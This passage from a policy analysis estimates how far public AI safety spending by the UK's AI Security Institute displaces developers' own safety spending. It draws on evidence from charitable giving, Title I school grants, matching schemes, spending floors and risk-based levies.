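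Dean and Larsen propose penalties for false reports. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they file under California's SB 53, and later in their financial reports, where a false statement carries more legal risk. Anthropic is a listed company and already publishes financial reports. Adding its safety spending by type and quarter would require little beyond giving up some secrecy, and would give researchers the record of developers' own spending needed for every comparison described above.

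## Estimating the offset of a public programme, and the conditions that reduce it

Developers have not published the spending records needed to measure the offset directly, so any estimate has to use a rate from theory or from another field. The table applies three such rates to a programme of £66m a year, the research budget that DSIT planned for AISI in 2025/26.

| Source of the rate | Offset rate | Change in developers' spending | Net addition |
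|---|---|---|---|
| Standard public-good model with three developers | 0.98 | −£64.6m | £1.4m |
| Charity experiments | 0.64 | −£42.2m | £23.8m |
| Studies of real donations | −0.06 | +£4.0m | £70.0m |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The highest net addition is about 50 times the lowest because the three rates are for very different givers. The first assumes a developer doesn't mind who pays for safety work. The second comes from small groups who could see exactly what the public money bought, and the third mostly from donors who knew little about what it bought.

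More research on charity would probably not narrow the range of estimates much. Even the average estimate for real donations depends on what a study counts as government support. *Government support and charitable donations* found that private giving tended to be higher where central government support was higher, but that studies combining several levels of government tended to show the opposite. De Wit and colleagues reviewed four theories of crowding out and concluded that none sufficiently explains the spread of results.

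### An estimate for each kind of work

A single offset rate for the whole programme hides differences between kinds of work. Suppose that £30m of the £66m pays for testing models, £26m for grants and the institute's own research, and £10m for free software tools. This split and the rates below are guesses, but the reasons for the rates come from evidence on each kind of work.

| Work | Public money | Plausible offset rate | Middle guess | Developers' cut at the middle guess |
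|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | £30m | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.4 | £12.0m |
| Research and grants | £26m | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 | £2.6m |
| Free tools | £10m | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | £0 |
| Whole programme | £66m | 0.06 to 0.47 | 0.22 | £14.6m |

On the middle guesses the programme adds about £51m of safety effort a year. The low and high rates give £62m and £35m.

Testing has the highest offset rate because a government test can replace work the developer would otherwise pay for. A rate near 0.7 would require customers and courts to trust the government's test about as much as the developer's own. A rate near 1 seems unlikely, since the institutes have found faults that companies missed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a non-profit grades developers, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of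 outside testers. Internal and outside testing went together at OpenAI, but this is weak evidence against crowding out, because a developer that takes testing seriously will do more of both.

Research grants displace less private effort, because a developer can't quickly replace its own team with 60 academic projects and spends little on the most theoretical questions. The upper figure of 0.3 allows for research close to a product, which developers might leave to universities. Free tools could displace private testing or add to it, depending on whether a company would have run the test without them.

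Rules don't fit in the table, because the state spends almost nothing on them. They probably raise total effort, as India's 2% rule did for social spending, even if some leading companies cut back. The current AI laws set no minimum amount of spending, so both the gain and the loss are likely to be small. The same index ranked the French developer Mistral last on safety, although the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules. One company's score is weak evidence of the law's effect, but it shows that strict rules don't guarantee high effort.

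### How much developers could withdraw

Developers can't withdraw more than they now spend on the work that the government takes over, so the highest possible offset rate falls as the programme grows. If they together spend £15m on the risks that £30m of public testing covers, the rate can't exceed 0.5. If the government doubles its testing to £60m, the limit falls to 0.25.

If the offset were complete, the industry would cut its safety spending by the full public budget of £66m, or about $88m. The cut could be larger only if several companies dropped separate versions of the same work. Split equally among five developers, $88m is about $18m each. On the assumptions in the previous section, Anthropic spends between $240m and $1.2bn a year on computing for safety research, so its share of the cut would be between 1.5% and 7% of that.

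If Anthropic's safety spending grew as fast as its computing and infrastructure costs, growth would make up for such a cut within three weeks and so hide it. Those costs rose from $2.33bn in the first half of 2025 to $8.95bn in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026).

A cut in staff would be easier to notice. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, suggested that the people working on AI safety might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at £400,000 a year each, the total is £120m, and a cut of £66m would remove 165 of them. Her estimate was rough and came before Anthropic moved more people to safety in the autumn.

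Outsiders could look for such a cut in job advertisements. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. If a developer stopped advertising for biological risk testers after AISI expanded its own biological testing, but kept recruiting for other safety work, that would suggest displacement. But the archive doesn't record transfers within a company, which is how Anthropic moved its staff.

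Published research is a poorer guide to how much safety work companies do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis of what the companies publish, warns that its measure has a doubtful connection to the quantity of real interest. A company can continue research it no longer publishes, and papers can keep appearing for months after the research has stopped.

### The three-year delay in American schools

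Displacement can also take years to appear. The best evidence comes from Title I, an American programme that has given school districts extra money for poor children since 1965. Districts also raise money from local taxes, so they can respond to a federal grant by raising less.

That response is hard to measure because poverty affects both the size of the grant and a district's ability to raise taxes. *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon, 2003) gets round this by using the timing of census updates. The federal government based the grants on census counts of poor children, which it updated only once every ten years. When the 1990 figures replaced the 1980 figures in 1993, some districts' grants jumped and others' fell, although poverty itself had changed gradually. Gordon tracked how other income changed in about 7,000 districts. The last column applies her results to a new public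 programme of £66m a year.

| Time since the grant changed | Change in a district's total revenue per extra $1 of grant | Offset rate | Net addition from £66m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | +$0.98 | 0.02 | £65m |
| Two years | +$0.54 | 0.46 | £36m |
| Three years | −$0.04 | 1.04 | −£2m |

A study that stopped after one year would have found that the federal money was all additional. By the third year, local revenue had fallen by $1.21 for each extra dollar of grant, and a slight rise in state aid made up only part of the loss. Over all three years, the British programme in the last column would add about half of the £198m the government spent.

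The delay makes sense for a district, which has to change tax rates and staffing one budget at a time. Developers can probably adjust computing power faster than staff. OpenAI moved computing power between models within a week in August 2026. AISI was three years old by November 2026, so if developers had responded to it as the districts did, most of the displacement from its early budgets would already have happened, and a study that began now would miss it.

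Gordon's estimates are imprecise, and she advises readers to look at their direction and significance instead of the exact figures. The three-year offset rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2, though the fall in local revenue is statistically clear. She also measured a change to an established programme, which *The Poverty Gap in School Spending* describes as more marginal than the introduction of Title I.

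Title I displaced less when it was introduced. *Federal Aid and Equality of Educational Opportunity* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) found that in the American South each dollar of Title I money raised school spending by 46 cents in the average district, and by almost a full dollar where districts had little scope to cut their own spending. A government that starts testing a risk developers have ignored should likewise expect little displacement, because developers have little effort to withdraw.

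### Paying only when developers pay

When a government runs its own programme, a developer can save money by cutting back its safety spending. Matching developers' contributions to a shared research fund can discourage this, because a developer that gives less also reduces the government's contribution.

The table uses the three developers from the standard model, who each have a budget of 100 and together spend 6.25 on safety without public money. Taxpayers outside this group pay for the government's part.

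| Government's method | Public money | Developers' money | Total | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own programme | 6.25 | 0.13 | 6.38 | 98% |
| £1 for each £1 from developers | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.50 | 0% |
| Its own programme, twice as large | 12.50 | 0 | 12.50 | 50% |
| Quadratic matching | 12.50 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 0% |

With these preferences, a match does not change developers' own spending. Each pound they give buys more safety work, which encourages giving, but the larger total makes further work less urgent, and the two effects cancel out.

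Quadratic matching is a formula for funding public goods that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. It adds the square roots of all the contributions to a project and squares the sum. If three developers give £1m each, the project receives £9m, of which the government pays £6m. If only one developer contributes, giving £3m, the government adds nothing. Public money therefore goes to projects that several developers want, which are the ones each has a reason to leave to the others. Trout (2024) proposed using the formula for safety research in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Developers and research institutions would suggest projects, and developers would choose which to support.

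The formula is easy to cheat. A developer could turn £1m into £4m by giving £250,000 through each of four subsidiaries. Companies could also agree to support each other's projects to collect the larger match, which would be a particular risk with so few developers. Trout recognises both problems and calls for more empirical tests. The formula would also never fund a test that every developer wants to avoid, so it suits research better than evaluations.

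Evidence on ordinary matching comes from charitable giving. In a meta-analysis by Clochard, Imai and colleagues, a 1% fall in the price of giving raised donations by about 2.4% when the discount came as a match, but by only 0.7% when donors got part of their money back. Standard theory predicts the same response to both. The gap was smaller outside the laboratory, and a company's finance department would probably notice that the two offers are worth the same. Developers may also fund their share by cutting their own research, in which case only the government's match is new money. The same doubt applies to companies' contributions to the Alignment Project.

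### Requiring developers to keep up their spending

A government could instead forbid recipients to cut their own effort. Congress tried this with Title I in 1970, when it banned districts from using the money to "supplant" state and local funding, according to *Every Dollar Counts*. Another rule penalised districts whose state and local revenue fell below 90% of the previous year's level. Gordon found that the second rule made no difference. Title I provided only about 2% of an average district's spending, so a district could replace every new federal dollar and stay well above the 90% line.

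The same rule would constrain a developer even less. A company that spent £100m on safety last year and would have spent £300m this year could cut that £300m by more than two-thirds and still comply with it. A useful minimum would have to grow with the company, perhaps as a share of its computing power.

A spending floor can also shift cuts to spending it doesn't cover. Lee (2026), in *Supplanting or Supplementing?*, studied Title I between 2008 and 2017, after states had tightened their control over school budgets. He compared districts just above and just below a poverty rate of 15%, where an extra grant begins. Districts above the line showed no systematic loss of operating revenue, though the estimates could not rule out a moderate one. But they spent 6% to 7% less on capital projects, mostly construction, which maintenance-of-effort rules largely leave out. Lee suggests that the controls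 shifted the displacement to capital spending.

Crossing the line raised Title I money by only about $8 per pupil, while capital spending was $85 per pupil lower, so it is hard to believe that the grant caused the whole difference. Lee argues that the per-pupil figure understates the grant, because the money depends on the number of poor children. Still, Baicker and Gordon (2006), in *The Effect of Mandated State Education Spending on Total Local Resources*, found something similar at the state level. When states had to spend more on schools, they cut some of their other aid to local governments, which then raised less revenue themselves and spent less on education and other programmes. Total education spending still rose, at the expense of programmes such as welfare, highways and hospitals.

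A developer required to maintain its testing budget could take the money from alignment research. The requirement would need to cover all safety effort, and an auditor would need to know what counts. AISI also has little to attach such a condition to, because it doesn't pay the developers it tests. It could refuse to test the models of a company that had cut its own safety work, but those models would most need testing.

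### Choosing what to fund and what to publish

The simplest way to limit displacement is to fund work that developers spend little on because it brings them little private return. Parts of the British government's October 2026 package fit this description. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £60m for a National Cyber Shield, £70m for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £65m for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. No AI developer was going to build a national cyber defence, so the direct offset should be close to zero, although the thermostat effect could still cause an indirect offset.

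In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the five most promising of 105 research areas included tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and tests for cyber capabilities. The survey recommended that funders pay for independent evaluations of this kind within two years. Experts rated how much each area mattered and how far $10m would advance it, but not whether a developer would have paid for the work anyway. Developers are more likely to hand over testing for these dangers than any other work. A funder could correct for this by multiplying each score by its estimate of 1 − c, where c is the offset rate. If c were 0.4, the score for the biological and chemical tests would fall from 20.2 to 12.1, putting them behind many areas that originally scored lower but that companies ignore.

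Work with no private return, by contrast, may produce results that developers never use. A funder can reduce this risk by choosing research that a developer would not start but could adopt with little effort, such as a published test that takes a day to run.

What an institute publishes also affects the offset. As in the earlier examples, a critical finding about a named model can push its developer to test more, while a published method lets developers spend less. No study appears to have measured either effect in AI. An institute that wanted to keep developers under pressure to test would publish both, with a delay for repairs.

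### Charging developers for the programme

A levy on developers would spare taxpayers the cost, but in the standard model it raises the offset from 98% to 100%, unless the levy exceeds what a developer was already spending on safety. A levy of £66m on five developers would cost each about £13m, and the largest could probably cut their safety budgets by that amount. The case for a levy is that the companies creating the risk should pay for it.

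A charge that varies with risk rewards developers for making their models safer, which a flat levy does not. Trout proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, in return for a government guarantee to cover disasters too large to insure. The government would put a cost on each kind of disaster and ask experts, including the developers, how likely it is. Suppose the fee is the expected cost of a £1bn accident. If a model has a 2% chance of causing one, the developer pays £20m. If £4m of extra safety work would cut the chance to 1.5%, the fee would fall by £5m, so the work would pay for itself.

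Public research can still crowd out private effort under this scheme. If a public project cut the risk to 1.5% first, the developer would pay £5m less without doing anything, and further work might no longer save enough to be worthwhile. The scheme also depends on honest estimates, and a developer has a reason to understate the danger of its own models. Trout proposes a payment rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected, with the option of ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Such payments have worked in some tests, but nobody appears to have tried them on estimates of catastrophes that have never happened.

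### When displacement is acceptable

Some displacement may be worth accepting, particularly in testing, because a government tester has no launch date to meet or share price to protect. It can also tell several companies about the same fault.

Suppose a developer spends £10m on testing its own model, and finds and fixes ten faults. A government institute then spends £10m on testing the same model, and the developer stops its own tests. The institute finds only eight of the ten faults, but three of those also occur in each of two rivals' models, and the rivals fix them as well. The total rises from ten repairs to 14, even though the offset was complete. If the institute had shared its findings only with the developer, there would have been eight repairs, two fewer than before the programme.

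This argument is strongest for tests that compare many companies' models and weakest for tests that a developer runs during training, which outside testers can hardly replace.

Replacing private tests with government ones also depends on access, which developers can refuse. If Anthropic had closed its own tests because AISI covered them, it would have released Mythos 5.1 without either set of tests. Public budgets can also shrink, and the energy executives' answers suggest that companies don't rebuild research when government money disappears. So a government that accepts the replacement of private tests takes on a duty to keep testing. The American center still had no permanent head in November 2026 and could not promise to do that.
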